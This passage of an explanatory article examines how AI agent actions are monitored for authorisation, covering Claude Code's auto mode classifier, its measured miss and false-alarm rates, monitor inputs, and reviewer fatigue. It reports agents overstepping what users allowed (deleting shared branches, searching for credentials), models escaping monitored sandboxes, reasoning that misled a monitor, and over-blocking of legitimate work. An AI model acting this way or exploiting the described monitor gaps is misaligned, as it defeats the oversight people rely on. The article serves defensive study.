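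The classifier compares the call with a list of forbidden kinds of action, then with a list of exceptions, and then with what the user asked for. It has to judge what the call would do, so if the agent writes a script and runs it, the classifier assesses the script's contents. A chain of commands counts as one action, although separate calls that are each permitted can still be improper when combined. The user must have authorised the action itself, "not just an action related to the user's goal". Anything the agent decides to do by itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

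Anthropic's examples come from its own incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work on the code), and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have been someone else's. A third agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. These actions all served the user's goal as the agent understood it, and auto mode is designed to block them.

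The classifier is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside party, even when the user asks for them. Users who want to do this must leave auto mode or run the command themselves, as Anthropic explained when it made auto mode the default.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter makes a yes-or-no decision on each call and errs towards blocking. If the filter blocks a call, the model reasons about the same call before making a final decision. Anthropic measured the classifier's errors on real calls by its employees, on real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, and on artificial attempts to leak data.

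| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17 per cent figure is the most relevant to permission but also the least certain, since with only 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic found that in most of the misses the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the history of the code. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no change that did more good than harm.

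### Facts that the action does not reveal

Sometimes a monitor can't tell whether an action is permitted from the action and the user's request alone. Zhu's *SwarmSafe-Delta* isolates this problem by pairing worlds that differ only in a fact such as a missing approval. An agent receives a recommendation from other agents, then chooses whether to check the requirement before acting, act at once, or do nothing.

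In one experiment with 959 such recommendations, the agent acted at once 218 times. All 218 actions were violations in the world where the requirement was unmet but broke no such requirement in the other world. A monitor that saw only the action would have to block it in both worlds or allow it in both. If it also had access to the approval record, it could tell the two worlds apart.

The other agents' advice largely determined what the agent did. The agent committed a violation in 218 of 219 cases when they recommended acting at once, and in none of 713 when they recommended checking first. Hiding the advice is a poor remedy. In Zhu's main experiment, with teams of four, hiding it lowered violations from 21.4 to 1.0 per cent, but also lowered success when the action was allowed from 96.5 to 55.9 per cent. On other tasks, where the agent could learn how to look up the requirement only from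 the advice, showing the advice raised the share of tasks completed without a violation from 14.6 to 88.7 per cent. These are artificial tasks with one action each, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often real agents break rules.

Programming agents face the same difficulty when they upload code. An upload to a team's private repository is routine, but the same command leaks the code if the repository is public. Anthropic therefore had the classifier check whether the destination is public, private or trusted. If a command could discard unsaved work, the classifier now also receives details of what would be discarded before the command runs. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with artificial attacks before and after Anthropic added this kind of context. The share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

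### Whether the monitor should read the agent's reasoning

More information does not always improve a monitor's judgement. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that monitors may review an agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. Claude Code's classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's messages or the tools' results. Anthropic removes the agent's messages because an agent could talk the classifier into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already agreed. It removes the tools' results because attackers can hide instructions in them.

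When Anthropic put both back, the classifier did worse on the overeager actions. When it instead removed the user's messages too, the classifier missed fewer overeager actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested. A monitor that checks for permission therefore needs the user's messages. With the chosen design, however, if the agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

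Incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests show that an agent's reasoning can both mislead and help a monitor. Three models attacked real systems during exercises that a faulty set-up had left connected to the internet. Anthropic later ran the records through two monitors, the auto mode classifier and an offline monitor that reads the agent's reasoning.

| Model | Actions auto mode would have blocked | What the offline monitor flagged |
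|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | About 1% of actions; about 50% with the reasoning removed |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | About 50% of its actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | The incident, but probably only because the model noticed the harm and wrote about it |

Mythos 5 had written repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated. The offline monitor treated this as true and classified the attack as permitted. The internal model's actions looked like an ordinary exercise, so only its reasoning clearly showed that anything was wrong. Auto mode let most of those actions through because its instructions tell it not to block the intended work of such exercises. All these errors concern authorisation, because each monitor could detect that the agent was attacking something but had to judge whether the target was part of the exercise.

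Recent tests give companies reason not to rely on monitoring actions alone. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that allow monitors to catch AI systems are weakening. In one test, researchers told models to break out of a simulated restricted environment while a monitor watched only their actions. Recent models escaped without raising an alarm more often than earlier ones.

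The result shows what models can do when instructed to, but not how often they do it in ordinary use. According to the Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), the count leaves out runs in which the model refused. Refusals made up 64 per cent of all runs for the model with the highest rate, a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. Anthropic regards monitoring actions and monitoring reasoning as complementary, because a model that hides its reasons may still take a forbidden action, and a model whose actions look harmless may reveal its purpose in its reasoning.

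### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms if improper actions are rare. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 100 are improper. If the monitor catches 90 per cent of these and flags 1 per cent of the rest, it raises 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones each day.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper | 90 | 10 | 100 |
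| Proper | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms are right, or about 1 in 12. In general, if b is the share of actions that are improper, d the share of those that the monitor catches and f the share of proper actions that it flags, the share of alarms that are right is

db / (db + f(1 − b))

For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate f would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.09 per cent. The share of correct alarms shrinks as agents behave better. If only 10 of the 100,000 actions are improper and f is still 1 per cent, the monitor raises 9 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones.

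The calculation also explains why Claude Code's classifier has a second stage. If its measured error rates applied to the same 100,000 actions, and the 52 overeager cases represented improper actions in general, the fast filter alone would catch about 93 of the 100 improper actions and block nearly 8,500 proper ones. About 1 alarm in 92 would be correct. With both stages, the classifier would catch 83 improper actions and block 400 proper ones, so about 1 alarm in 6 would be correct. The second stage would prevent about 8,000 false alarms but let through ten more improper actions.

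OpenAI has published figures on its internal monitor, which reviewed tens of millions of coding runs over five months, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. About 1,000 conversations, many of them deliberate tests, triggered alerts of moderate severity, and none triggered the highest level. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish how much the monitor misses, because the figures exclude violations that neither it nor an employee noticed.

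### What false alarms cost

If a person spends three minutes on each of the 1,089 alarms, the company needs about 54 hours of review a day. Reviewers may also stop looking closely when nearly everything they see is harmless. Anthropic studied this with 1,053 paid testers, who approved or rejected an agent's commands one at a time. Anthropic replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6 per cent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers caught about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. They may have been less careful than real users because they were not working on their own projects, but real users approve 97 per cent of requests to approve a command.

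Blocking actions automatically saves the reviewer's time, but false alarms disrupt the agent's work. In Claude Code, a blocked agent receives the reason and usually finds another way, so a single false alarm leads to one retry. False alarms accumulate over a long task. If each of 200 checked calls has a 0.4 per cent chance of being wrongly blocked, 55 per cent of such tasks will have at least one false block. When nobody is present to answer questions, three blocks in a row end the run. A false alarm is more disruptive with the classifier described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which monitors internal tests for escape attempts, because it ends the task and alerts a human as soon as it flags an action.

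False alarms mainly harm people whose work is sound but unusual. Suppose that 999 of the 99,900 proper actions in the example are of an unfamiliar kind, such as repairing a damaged database by hand, and account for half of the 999 false alarms. The monitor then blocks half of the unusual actions but only 0.5 per cent of the ordinary ones. Someone who saw only the average of 1 per cent would miss this difference. Security research is a real example of such work. Anthropic does not use its cybersecurity or auto mode classifiers in its own cybersecurity tests because they would flag too much of the intended work.

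Telling agents to be more careful has a similar drawback. Zhu tested an instruction to check all requirements before acting. It reduced violations by 8.9 percentage points, but it also reduced success by the same amount in the world where the action was allowed.

When an agent is unsure whether an action is permitted, the user can settle the question, which is often not true when the agent is unsure whether the action is harmful. For example, an agent that wants to delete branches on the shared server can ask whether the user meant to include those, and the deletion is permitted if the user says yes. But the answer is useful only if the user reads the question. Claude Code users reject 3 per cent of requests to approve a single action but 39 per cent of plans. Asking once for approval of the whole plan may therefore produce more considered answers than asking before every command.
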